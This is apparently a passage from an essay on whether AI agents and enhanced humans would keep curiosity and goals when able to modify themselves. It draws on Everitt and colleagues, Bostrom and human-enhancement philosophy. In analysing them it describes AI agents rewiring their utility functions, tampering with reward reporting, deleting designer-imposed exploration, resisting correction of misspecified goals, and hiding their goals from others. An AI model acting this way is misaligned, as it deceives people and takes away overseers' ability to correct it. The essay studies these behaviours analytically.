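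Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of judging a future in which the agent's goals have changed. Let u₁ be the utility function it has now, u₂ the one it will have after this step's choice, and so on. A hedonistic agent judges each step by the goals that it will have at the time, so it maximises the expected value of

u₂(step 1) + γu₃(step 2) + γ²u₄(step 3) + …

A realistic agent judges every step by the goals it has now:

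u₁(step 1) + γu₁(step 2) + γ²u₁(step 3) + …

It also predicts that its future self will act on whatever goals or policy it has by then. An ignorant agent uses its present goals too, but assumes it will keep behaving as it does now, however it modifies itself.

### The price of permanent satisfaction

Suppose a mind with a discount factor of 0.9 values learning for its own sake. If it stays curious, it expects to learn 0.6 units per step. It could instead rewire itself to always be satisfied, so that every step would score 1 by its new goals. But it would then have little reason to investigate anything and would learn only 0.1 units per step.

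| How the mind judges its future | Value of staying curious | Value of rewiring | What it does |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewires itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic mind judges rewiring itself by how satisfied it would be afterwards, which is completely, while the realistic mind judges it by how much it would learn, which is very little. The ignorant mind expects to learn 0.6 per step whether or not it rewires itself, so it might do so for no reason. It would then get 1 instead of 6 by its original standard.

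Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. Whatever a hedonistic agent originally wanted, setting its score permanently to 1 is an optimal choice, because 1 is the highest value any future can have. This is true even if the agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour. In their example, an AI plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that changes its utility function. After using the bug, it no longer needs to find good moves, only to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

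At worst, they suggest, a hedonistic agent could end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its score. That agent would still have a reason to learn about threats, but about little else. In milder cases, the agent wouldn't mind if somebody switched it off.

The ignorant agent provably expects the same value however it modifies itself, so it has no reason to avoid damaging itself. Such damage counts as self-modification, as when a Mars rover drives into a rock and breaks its computer.

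The result for realistic agents is the closest to what Omohundro predicted. If the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its present goals, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by those goals. The proof goes one step at a time. If a possible successor would act worse after a particular observation, adopting it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent wouldn't do it. The agent must also give every possible observation some probability. Otherwise, a successor that acted worse only after an observation given zero probability would seem harmless.

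Hibbard proved something similar in 2012, but he assumed that an agent would change itself only for a strict improvement, which he thought was reasonable because a change that gains nothing isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result also holds for ignorant agents, which don't know that a change could hurt them. They dropped his assumption, so their realistic agent can break ties in any way and still make only harmless changes. They also don't require designers to punish self-modification, so the agent can adopt a faster program that behaves the same way.

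However, the proof covers only what the agent does, not why it does it. Almost any policy is optimal for some goal, even if that goal is just to follow the policy. A mind that loves learning could therefore replace that love with the goal of following exactly the policy that the love of learning would have led it to follow. It would learn just as much, so by its original goal it has no reason to make the swap, and no reason to avoid it unless it cares about why it learns.

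A mind can keep a goal and still pursue it in a disappointing way. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic chess player might still tamper with the program that reports whether it has won. A realistic mind that wanted only to predict its observations correctly could keep that goal forever and still use a delusion box to cut itself off from the world.

### Curiosity as a means

Suppose instead that a mind wants to cover the Moon in statues. With its curiosity drive, it achieves 0.7 of this goal per step, which is worth 7. If it calculated what was worth learning instead, it would achieve 0.8, worth 8. A realistic mind would therefore delete the drive. Like the mind that loved learning, it judges the edit by its present goals, but in this case the edit serves those goals.

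The drive may survive if it is hard to remove. The edit gains only 1, so it isn't worthwhile if the time, materials or risk involved outweigh that gain. A more patient mind would accept a greater burden, because with a discount factor of 0.99 a constant score is worth 100 times its value per step, and the same edit gains 10. Minds that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present therefore have the most reason to make a difficult edit.

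Even a small amount of final value can protect the drive. If the mind also gets 0.15 per step from being curious for its own sake, keeping the drive is worth 8.5 in total, so the mind keeps it. But if the mind later finds a way of calculating that achieves 0.9 per step, it will delete the drive. A weak love of curiosity could therefore survive several upgrades and then disappear because the alternatives had improved, even though the mind cared about it as much as before.

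A mind that loves learning might delete part of its curiosity too. If it learned 0.7 per step by calculation and only 0.6 by following its drive, it would do better to remove the urge to investigate and the pleasure of investigating. It would still want knowledge for its own sake, but it would feel none of what humans feel when they are curious. It would keep those feelings only if it valued them as well as the knowledge.

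Sometimes a mind can do without investigating at all. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge or intelligence of its own, and may prefer to have less if they are costly to maintain. A sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. (He adds that academics can sometimes observe something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

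But he also gives a reason why a mind with a very modest goal might never stop checking its work. An agent that wanted to make 32 paperclips could make them, check that there were 32, and then check again. Each check would make it only slightly more certain, but that would be reason enough to continue if it had nothing better to do. Such a mind would pursue accurate beliefs about its paperclips indefinitely without being curious about them.

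### Realistic minds that stop exploring

Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents may turn themselves into agents that don't explore. An agent decides whether exploring is worthwhile using its own probabilities. If it starts out almost certain that every untried path leads to disaster, it will never take one and never discover its mistake. Designers can guard against this by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, but by the agent's own estimate, these random actions usually lower its expected utility.

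Suppose a familiar option scores 0.8 per step, and the agent is almost certain that an untried option scores only 0.2. If its designers make it try the new option 5% of the time, it expects an average of

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77,

which is worth 7.7. It could get 8 by removing the random actions, so it removes them. If the untried option actually scores 1 every time, the agent has thrown away the chance of a future worth 10.

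The agent in this example has kept its goals but lost a habit that would have corrected its beliefs. Even a mind that loved learning could make the same mistake if it wrongly believed it had nothing to learn from some subject. Goal preservation is therefore better at keeping a mind interested in the truth than at keeping its beliefs accurate.

The warning that realistic agents may stop learning is about learning values. Some researchers would like an AI to work out what it should value as it goes along. If this process changes its utility function, a realistic agent will judge the change by its current function and want to switch the process off, though it could still learn facts.

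Something similar could fix a curious mind's interests in place. A mind that valued learning about beetles above all else would refuse to develop a passion for stars, because that would take time away from beetles. If it instead valued learning about whatever it understood least, it could move from beetles to stars without changing its goal. Once a mind can protect its goals, it will protect them as they are at that point, including any mistakes. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified goal. For example, a machine accidentally trained to value raw surprise might resist developers who tried to stop it from watching random noise on a television.

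The same way of judging gives a mind a reason not to edit its beliefs directly. A forecaster expects her best Brier score from the probability she believes, so by her own estimate, any edit to that belief would make it less accurate. Hibbard makes a related point about his agents, which can't recognise a better model of the world by using their current model to look ahead and have to look back at what they have observed. A realistic mind that wants accuracy therefore has reason to refuse an edit that raises its confidence, but to accept evidence that raises it. A hedonistic mind lacks this protection if it can edit itself to be pleased with any beliefs it has.

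### Good reasons to change a goal

Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that a mind may sometimes do better by changing its goals. The proof for realistic agents doesn't cover most of their exceptions, because it assumes that neither what an agent observes nor what it values depends on how it has modified itself. The model also assumes that storing and applying goals uses no resources.

The assumption about observations fails in bargaining, because other minds may react to an agent's goals if they can see them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds to its utility function a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, then reveals this to potential attackers. This makes the threat credible, so the agent may never have to carry it out. Bostrom gives a friendlier example: an agent makes keeping its commitments a final goal and lets potential partners verify this,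 so they can trust it to fulfil its side of a deal.

A mind could bargain in the same way by giving up part of its curiosity. Suppose a mind that learns 0.6 per step has a neighbour with an enormous library, which the neighbour will share only with minds that have no interest in its defences. If giving up that interest raises the mind's learning to 0.8 per step, accepting is worth 8 by its present goals and refusing is worth 6, so it should accept. This works only if the neighbour can inspect the mind's goals. Otherwise, the mind would do better to keep the interest and claim to have none.

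Others may also have preferences about what a mind should want, and Bostrom notes that an agent could change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. For example, an AI that depended on customers who liked curious assistants might adopt some curiosity to please them, even if it had worked well without any.

Limited resources can also justify dropping part of a goal. Bostrom says that an agent has reason to do this when storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will make a difference. For example, a mind leaving the Earth for good might have a highly detailed interest in whale song. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the interest will ever matter, and 5 units of utility are at stake if it does, keeping it has an expected value of 0.005 units. The mind should delete it if storing it would reduce utility by 0.01 units. Omohundro thinks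 this situation is probably unlikely, and it should become rarer as storage requires fewer resources.

Some goals are about an agent's own goals. Omohundro gives a deliberately obscure example, an agent whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting the stored function. Bostrom gives a more natural example, an agent that wants to become someone motivated by compassion. A mind could also want to become curious, or find its curiosity undignified and want to be rid of it. The model can't represent either wish, because in it an agent's utility depends on what the agent does and observes but not on what it has turned itself into.

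Bostrom also mentions a case in which an agent's understanding of the world changes so much that it has to translate its old goals into new terms. A child who wants to know where ghosts live will eventually learn that there aren't any. She could then drop the question or become interested in why people think they see ghosts. Her original goal may not determine which response is more faithful to it.

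### How far humans fit

The proof applies to an agent that has an explicit utility function and maximises it perfectly, and humans are not like that. Omohundro expects self-improving AIs to approach this ideal because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could waste time and energy travelling in circles. Competitors and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but a mind that can inspect its own design can look for all its weaknesses and remove any that don't take too many resources to fix.

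Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out an argument inspired by this reasoning. If an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, somebody could offer it a series of trades that would leave it certain to lose something it values. We should therefore expect advanced AIs to act as if they maximised expected utility.

But being open to exploitation does little harm if nobody is around to exploit you. Bostrom makes this point about beliefs that break the rules of probability. A bookmaker could profit from them, but an agent that never bets, or expects to meet no such bookmaker, has little to lose by keeping them and may save itself some effort. Enhanced humans who could edit themselves might reasonably leave many inconsistencies in their beliefs and goals, so they would not necessarily become the kind of agent described in the proof.

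Arbital distinguishes wanting stable preferences from being able to preserve them when modifying oneself. A mind that doesn't understand how its parts produce its motives may have no safe way to improve itself, and would then have to either risk changing its goals or stay as it is. People using the first crude technologies for changing their brains would presumably be in this position.

People don't always try to keep their goals, either. Bostrom suggests that humans often let their goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who loses interest in law and takes up botany may have discovered what she wanted all along. But he thinks people also willingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children might decide to have a child, predicting that she will come to value it for its own sake.

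Bostrom offers several explanations for why a person might have the child despite a tendency to preserve their current goals. They may place final value on becoming someone who cares about another individual. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, and accept the change in goals that comes with them. People may also alter some goals because they conflict with others. A bored student who enrols on a course hoping to become fascinated by it could have similar reasons.

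Human motives are also partly hedonistic. Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as steering towards experiences they expect to enjoy, as well as states of the world they want. But people don't welcome every pleasant illusion equally. Hibbard, who would avoid any delusion about how his dogs were doing, is still happy to watch a film. He knows the film is make-believe, so it doesn't affect his beliefs about the real world.

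A simple way to combine the two motives is to give a weight of w to how satisfied a person will be and 1 − w to what she values now. Suppose she learns 0.6 per step and is 0.6 satisfied, so staying as she is has a value of 6. Rewiring herself to be always satisfied, while learning only 0.1 per step, has a value of

10w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 9w.

This is greater than 6 if w is above about 0.56, so she will rewire herself only if she cares more about her future satisfaction than about her present values. Now suppose a milder edit would make her equally satisfied but let her go on learning 0.5 per step. Its value is

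10w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 5w,

and she will accept it if w is above 0.2. Many people who would never take the titanium-cube pill might accept permanent contentment if it cost them only a sixth of what they would otherwise have learned.

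## Whether people would choose to stay curious

The woman who weighed contentment against a sixth of her learning had to balance only how satisfied she would be and how well the outcome matched her values. People also have opinions about their own motives. Some are glad to be curious, and others would love to stop wondering. If they could edit their curiosity, they could act on those opinions.

### Wanting to be curious

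In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read about shipwrecks. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as wanting to want to read about shipwrecks. In Frankfurt's example, an unwilling drug addict hates his craving and struggles against it, while a willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

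Two equally curious people could make opposite choices if they were able to edit their own interests. For example, both might be reading about shipwrecks at two in the morning. One likes being the kind of person who does this, and if she woke up one day and found shipwrecks dull, she would want her old interest back. The other has to be at work by eight and wishes he could lose interest in the subject.

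Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. Similarly, a surgeon might want to stay curious about astronomy but not want it to take up her evenings. She could choose an edit that preserved her curiosity but reduced its effect on her behaviour. Her friends might then wrongly conclude that she had lost interest in astronomy.

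The wish for relief is harder to interpret. Suppose a man has wondered every day for twenty years what happened to his missing brother, and he says he wants to stop. If he would be just as happy to learn the answer, he wants relief from one painful question, and removing all his curiosity would be a drastic way to get it. But if he finds all wondering tiresome and doesn't care whether an answer or a pill ends it, he has no second-order attachment to curiosity.

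Frankfurt's account doesn't settle which desire should prevail. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should have more authority than the desire it is about. Someone might wish to be less curious only because a strict teacher told her that asking questions was rude. A thorough enough edit could also remove both a person's curiosity and any wish to have it back.

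Wanting to change one's personality currently has a fairly small effect on it. Emily Reynolds (2020) cites a 2016 study in which 78% of people wanted more of at least one of the "Big Five" personality traits. Of the five, openness to experience is the closest to curiosity. *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020) found that people who strongly wanted to change a trait tended to change in that direction. But for openness, their extra growth over 16 weeks was only about 0.05 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. If an effective drug or implant existed, how curious people wanted to be would matter much more.

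### Which traits people would enhance

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies on whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. In *Putting a Price on Empathy*, Carter (2015) writes that participants rated 19 traits by how much each mattered to a person's identity, then said whether they would enhance them. They were much more reluctant to enhance the traits they considered fundamental. They rated empathy and kindness the most fundamental, and only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness.

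Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the full list of traits, ordered from least to most fundamental, and curiosity isn't on it. Reflexes came first, rote memory second, concentration seventh, creativity eleventh and motivation fifteenth. If people think of curiosity as something like creativity or motivation, it would fall somewhere in the more fundamental half, and they would be fairly reluctant to alter it. If they think of it as a mental skill, they might be happy to have more.

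The participants' most common worry was that they would no longer be authentically themselves. Someone who refuses a kindness pill for this reason would presumably also refuse a pill that made her less kind, although the studies asked only about enhancement. So attachment to identity might protect a person's existing level of curiosity. It would protect much less against side effects. People were far more willing to enhance concentration, and a drug that kept them on task might work partly by making them less interested in everything else.

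The reluctance also depended on wording. When an advertisement said that a drug would enable a person's fundamental self rather than enhance it, participants became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental ones. The trait in that study was social comfort, meaning how relaxed people feel when they meet strangers, and Carter doubts that the same wording would work for kindness. Advertisers could use it to sell either more curiosity, as a return to the child who always asked why, or less, as the quiet mind a person was meant to have.

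These refusals also may not mean that people are satisfied with their present character. Philosophy, et cetera (2009) argues that someone can decline a drug for empathy and still want to become more empathetic, though she might prefer to do it by listening to people. But *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), by Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin, found a similar pattern without mentioning drugs. Its 800 participants reported less desire to change their honesty, compassion and fairness than their anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after the researchers adjusted for how much of each trait people already had. The study isn't a replication of the drug studies, and Goodwin worked on both, but it suggests that distrust of pills doesn't fully explain the refusals.

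A much larger survey suggests that many people would refuse enhancement in general. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The demand for human enhancement technologies* (2026) describes an experiment with a nationally representative sample of 5,556 Americans, who each read about a hypothetical technology. About 53% said they would adopt it, and about 28% would refuse it whatever the benefit. Calling the technology an enhancement instead of a restoration reduced the share willing to adopt it by about five percentage points. People who would never adopt any enhancement would keep their curiosity by default, whether or not they valued it.

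Identity may protect accuracy less well than it protects curiosity. In Overcoming Bias' *Improved Cores Unwanted*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects a parallel to the drug studies, in that the more important a belief is to who we are, the less eager we are to improve it with evidence. His guess fits the negotiators who couldn't predict a judge's decision fairly once they knew which side they were on. A person's pride in her inquiring mind could lead her to avoid finding out how often she was wrong.

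### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

Survey respondents think they can easily imagine having a better memory. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some experiences are so unlike anything we have had before that we can't know what they are like until we have them.

Paul distinguished two ways an experience can transform someone. An epistemically transformative experience teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise. The standard example is Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour, seeing red for the first time. A personally transformative experience changes your core preferences, or what it is like to be you. Having a first child is usually both. Paul thinks people lack the information to decide whether to have one by imagining how much they would like it, which is how they often try to decide. They also can't rely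 on their present preferences, because parenthood tends to change them.

In *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, Lyreskog and McKeown (2022) argue that a choice is rational, in the sense of fitting your own values, only if you have enough relevant information. Some enhancements would be transformative experiences, which by definition deny you that information in advance, so it may be impossible to choose them rationally. They compare this to a game show in which you want the box with more money, but nothing you know about the boxes helps you choose: one is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one.

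You can't know exactly what swimming is like before you try it, but you can watch swimmers and ask whether they enjoy it. The first person to undergo a radical cognitive upgrade would have nobody to ask. Suppose she now loves spending a weekend working through a difficult proof, and after the upgrade she would see at a glance why it was true. She might feel the same delight many times a day. Or the proof might feel as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4 does now, and she might find nothing else that delights her.

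If she wants the upgrade so that she can cure a disease, she might not need to know what it feels like. Paul also suggested that people can choose a transformative experience for the sake of revelation, to discover what it is like and who they will become. This gives a curious person a special reason to accept an upgrade. But the upgrade could also end her curiosity, and being curious about it doesn't help her judge whether the discovery is worth that loss.

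### Giving future selves a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew first responded to Paul by treating the problem as one of uncertainty. If you don't know how much you will value an experience, you can give each possible answer a probability, perhaps using evidence from other people, and work out the expected value as usual. Paul replied that the information is inaccessible, not just uncertain. Even if Pettigrew is right about that, there is still the question of whose values should decide.

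In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposed that you should combine the values of your past, present and future selves. Each self gives a utility to each possible outcome, and you take a weighted average:

U(outcome) = α₁u₁(outcome) + α₂u₂(outcome) + … + αₙuₙ(outcome),

where the weights α add up to 1. You then choose whichever act has the highest expected value of U.

Suppose a woman of 40 who loves finding things out is considering an upgrade that would make her calmer and more capable but no longer curious. By her present values, the life she has now is worth 8 out of 10 and the upgraded life is worth 3. Her upgraded self would give the upgraded life a 9. If she stays as she is, all her selves share her present values, so that option is worth 8. If she upgrades, and her curious selves have a total weight of a, that option is worth

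3a + 9(1 − a) = 9 − 6a.

This is greater than 8 only if a is less than one-sixth.

One simple way to set the weights is to count every year of her life equally. If she has 40 years left, her curious selves and her upgraded selves have equal weight, the upgrade is worth 6, and she should refuse it. If she has 1,000 years left, her curious selves have a weight of only 40/1,040, the upgrade is worth about 8.8, and she should accept it. The switch from refusing to accepting comes at 200 years. An extremely long life might therefore make it rational to give up curiosity, because her upgraded years would far outnumber her curious ones.

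That seems like too much power for selves that will exist only if she creates them. It also makes the proposal easy to exploit. If the edit left her delighted with everything, her future selves would rate any life at 10, much like the hedonistic agents that rewire themselves to be permanently satisfied. Pettigrew doesn't require equal weights, so she could give less weight to selves that have little in common with her. If each upgraded year counted for a tenth as much as a curious one, the upgrade would be worth only about 7.3 even if she had 1,000 years left, and she would keep her curiosity.

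She also has to put both sets of ratings on one scale. If her upgraded self gives a 9 to a preference that is only as strong as one her present self would give a 7, the comparison is unfair, and it isn't clear how anyone could check for this. The proposal makes the choice much more explicit, but she still has to decide how much her future opinion should count.

### Agar's case for staying close to human

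The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that most people who properly understood radical enhancement would decline it. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) sets out Agar's argument and replies to it. Agar favours moderate enhancement, which would improve people to levels within or close to what humans can now achieve, and rejects radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond those levels. His benchmarks for humans are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122.

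Agar argues that some experiences and ways of living have value for members of one species but not necessarily for members of another, so humans should evaluate enhancements by human standards, not by how much they increase a capacity. He accepts that humans want long lives and greater mental powers, but worries that pursuing them to extremes would serve some human values at the expense of others. For example, people who could live extremely long lives might become more afraid of death and less attached to the people and causes they love now.

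A similar argument applies to curiosity. People value the slow process of understanding something difficult, and that experience depends on their limits. An upgraded mind might understand far more physics than Einstein without ever spending ten years confused about gravity. It would be enormously improved as measured objectively by how much it knows, but by human standards it may have lost one of the best things about doing physics.

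Blackford doubts that all humans share a rich set of values. Many people like to deepen their understanding of the world, but how much they like it varies between cultures and individuals. Human values may also include dissatisfaction with human limits, and Blackford takes up the philosopher Niko Kolodny's question of why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human". In an earlier book, Jonathan Glover suggested that we might one day reach the limit of what our minds can understand about the universe, and that our descendants might thank us for raising that limit. Someone who wanted that understanding would have a human reason to go beyond human abilities.

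Agar's argument also assumes that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people judge their lives. Blackford thinks we have no real alternative to choosing by our present desires and values, since he doesn't believe in any objective values that could overrule them. This is close to how a mind that protects its goals would choose. But he adds that our present outlook includes some openness to our values changing. People take up new careers and move abroad knowing that their opinions will change, and they don't regard this as a kind of death.

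He admits that this openness may not extend to radical enhancement, which is one reason he prefers gradual change. A person who improved her memory slightly could check after a year whether she still enjoyed a puzzle, and stop there if she didn't. This would also answer much of Paul's worry, because she would learn something from each step about the next. It works only if she still cares about the result when she checks.

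### What Chip would lose

Greater abilities might threaten curiosity by making answers too easy to get. In the draft essay *The Examined Life*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2026) imagines a man called Chip with a brain device called the Curiosity Detector. The device, which never makes a mistake, detects every question that occurs to him, and a moment later he knows the answer.

Friedman uses "curiosity" very broadly, to mean having a question for any reason. Chip is still curious in that sense, but he never inquires. If he wakes up in a hotel and wonders where he is, he doesn't look around or search his memory. He doesn't check the weather or think about what to wear, and he has no reason to read the street signs on his way to a conference. When he sees an old friend and wonders how she is, he already knows, so he can only say he is glad she is doing well.

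Friedman shows how odd this is by describing another man, X, who takes a drug that leaves him with no questions at all. X wouldn't look for cars before crossing the road, so he would not live long. Chip would be much better informed and safer, but he would pay attention to the world in almost the same way, because he already knows what he would learn by looking. Loud noises might still make both men turn their heads. Friedman calls Chip an epistemic zombie because he has enormous knowledge but does hardly any thinking.

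She concludes that inquiry is valuable for its own sake and that Chip is worse off without it. Her conclusion separates inquiry from knowledge, two final values that are easy to confuse. Somebody who values only knowledge has no use for inquiry once knowledge arrives by itself. But people who do crosswords don't usually need the answers for anything, and they would be annoyed if you filled them in. The Caltech students were closer to Chip, since they spent tokens to be told the answers to trivia questions.

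The German writer Gotthold Lessing made an extreme version of this choice in 1778. He said that if God held all truth in one hand, and in the other only the striving for truth, on the condition that he would always be wrong, he would take the striving. Few people would go that far, and a mind that did would make terrible predictions and never become more accurate, however much it loved inquiry.

One weakness of Friedman's case is that Chip loses many things at once. He can't have a normal conversation, he never has an insight of his own, and he may lack the kinds of understanding that come only from reasoning something through. Perhaps his life seems bad because he lacks these things, and inquiry matters only because it leads to them. Friedman acknowledges this possibility and says the rest of her argument will have to wait. Chip also can't turn the device off. If he idly wonders when his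 wife will die, he finds out, whether or not he wants to know. If he could turn it off, he could use it to look up train times instantly and still solve the crossword himself.

Friedman uses a second character, Bud, to test whether any kind of inquiry would be enough. Bud wears an infallible device instead of having an implant, and he asks it all his questions out loud. He is inquiring, since he does something to get an answer, but he never asks another person or himself, or looks at the world to find out. Friedman thinks Bud's life is hardly better than Chip's. Both lack contact with the things they are curious about, so a person could want to keep inquiring and still choose a way of doing it that gave her little of what made inquiry worthwhile.

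Yet asking a reliable source is often sensible. Friedman imagines a game show in which you win a million dollars if you correctly say how many jellybeans are in a giant vat. You could count them one by one, but it would be foolish not to ask the man who filled the vat, who never lies about such things. If you make the same kind of choice every time, though, you turn into Bud. Because each choice is sensible on its own, a person who valued inquiry could give it up without ever deciding to.

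Friedman stipulates that Chip will keep having questions. The information-gap theory gives this some support, since an answer can reveal a gap you hadn't noticed, and a broad interest in birds could supply questions for years. But many of our questions come from looking at things more closely than we need to, and Chip has little reason to do that. With fewer surprises to prompt questions, his curiosity might gradually fade, even though the device doesn't act on it directly.

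Some experts already disagree about a milder version of this question. In 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts how AI would change people's curiosity and capacity to learn by 2035. Forty-two per cent expected more positive change than negative, 29% the reverse, 23% a fairly equal mixture and 5% little or no change. The survey collected opinions about ordinary people with new tools and did not measure curiosity itself. Very few of the experts who also wrote essays said curiosity would grow stronger.

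The essays differ on whether easy answers end an inquiry or start one. Tom Wolzien, a media analyst, said that AI lets him follow up questions about subjects, such as methane, that he couldn't otherwise understand. Maggie Jackson, an author, worried that relying on AI undermines people's ability to tolerate the stress of not knowing, which she said they need to stay curious. They could both be right about different people, since some may use the first answer to find more questions and others may stop there.

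### Running out of interesting things

A mind that stayed curious might eventually run out of things worth investigating. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character called Peer lives in a simulated world and edits his own mind. During one period he is passionate about carving table legs and has made more than 160,000. Software he set up will eventually replace this passion with another chosen at random.

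In *Complex Novelty* (2008), part of a series of essays on what would make a very long life worth living, Yudkowsky used Peer to argue that feeling absorbed isn't enough. Carving a table leg might teach you something the first time, and perhaps the hundredth, but after that you are only repeating what you know. He thinks a good life requires learning deeply new things, not the same lesson with different details. A mind of fixed size could learn only a limited number of them. A larger mind could understand more, so people who wanted to keep learning might need to keep upgrading themselves.

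Agar advises people to stay near human levels to protect what they value, but Yudkowsky thinks that people who stayed there forever would lose one of those values, because they would run out of new things to learn. The two might agree about the next century, since a person with 50 years left can't learn everything a human can and so has little need for a larger mind to keep her interested. Their disagreement matters for someone who expects to live for a million years.

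Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) defends boredom, the feeling that pushes people to move on to something new. Somebody who deleted her boredom could repeat the best day of her life indefinitely without complaint. Yudkowsky considers boredom an important human value but doesn't expect every intelligent mind to have it. He thinks a machine without it could eat identical cheesecakes forever.

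In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world whose technology has solved all of its practical problems. People there could easily alter their brains so that they never felt bored. He therefore distinguishes between feeling interested in something and its being objectively interesting. Peer is fascinated by table legs, but a warehouse full of them seems to offer very little objective interest. It is hard to say what objective interestingness is, or why someone who felt fascinated should care about lacking it.

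Bostrom also suggests that ordinary lives may already become much less interesting early on. A baby discovers that solid objects and other people exist, and few adults learn anything as important in their forties. If that decline doesn't ruin middle age, perhaps a slower rate of discovery wouldn't ruin the ten-thousandth year of life either.

Frankfurt's distinction gives us no grounds for criticising Peer. He loves carving table legs, and he arranged to have passions of this kind, so he has the desires he wants to have. If anything is wrong with his life, it must be that he wants the wrong things, and many people will be reluctant to say that. But he does show how a person could keep the pleasure of being absorbed while giving up curiosity about the world. Someone who only wanted to be interested could become fascinated by table legs with much less effort than it takes to discover something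 new.

### What we would want if we knew more

People who disagree about Peer might hope that better-informed people would agree. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

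In his simplest example, a man called Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this, so giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A.

The same method is poorly suited to testing whether people would choose to value accurate beliefs, because we would have to imagine them fully informed before asking whether they approved of being so. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, may not want to know her test result. To find out what she would want if she knew more, we have to imagine that she already knows the result, so her dread of finding out can't affect her answer in the usual way. If her informed self is glad to know, this doesn't show that her uninformed self had a reason to ask.

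The informed self might even recommend ignorance if she learned that the result was bad and decided that her actual self would be happier not knowing it. Extrapolation would then use accurate beliefs to conclude that the person shouldn't have them. Fred's example also supports accuracy only as a means, because he needs a true belief about the boxes to get the diamond. Extrapolated volition might still be a good way to decide what an AI should do, but it can't provide independent evidence that people would want accurate beliefs for their own sake.

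Coherent extrapolated volition has a different difficulty with curiosity, because people who "knew more" in the required sense might not have inquired into anything. The procedure simply supplies the knowledge. They would be in something like Chip's position, and might no longer care about finding things out because so little was left to find. But the procedure also makes people more like who they wished they were. Those who wished they were more curious would become so, and would then be likely to approve of curiosity. The result could depend heavily on which change came first.

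The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops a general objection of this kind in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). A person can be idealised in many ways, and the resulting selves may disagree. One version of you might read all of philosophy and then meditate for a century, while another might do the same things in the opposite order. If the first ended up devoted to discovery and the second regarded it as a restless habit, you couldn't settle the matter by asking which was better informed. You could prefer the version whose development seemed more reasonable to you, but then you would be relying on the present standards you had hoped to improve.

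Carlsmith doesn't prove that idealised selves must diverge. Yudkowsky anticipated that extrapolation might produce a wide spread of answers, so the AI he proposed would act only where people's wishes cohered. If nearly every reasonable way of idealising people left them curious, that would be good evidence that their curiosity was not just a result of ignorance, but nobody can run this test. Carlsmith thinks that at some point people may have to choose what to value without an ideal self to guide them, and a person deciding whether to keep her curiosity would have to do so while still curious.

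## How motives change when nobody chooses the change

Someone who decides to keep her curiosity may still lose it. She might accept an upgrade that has the side effect of weakening it decades later, or learn so much that her old questions stop making sense. Even if she never changes, less curious minds might multiply faster until hardly anyone like her is left.

### Small errors that grow

Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it judges the future by its present goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked whether an almost perfectly rational agent would be almost as safe.

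They considered four kinds of imperfect agent. The first doesn't always choose the best action. The other three always choose the action they judge best, but one has a slightly wrong utility function, another has slightly wrong beliefs about what it will observe next, and the third cares too little about the future. The losses can grow over time only with the first kind.

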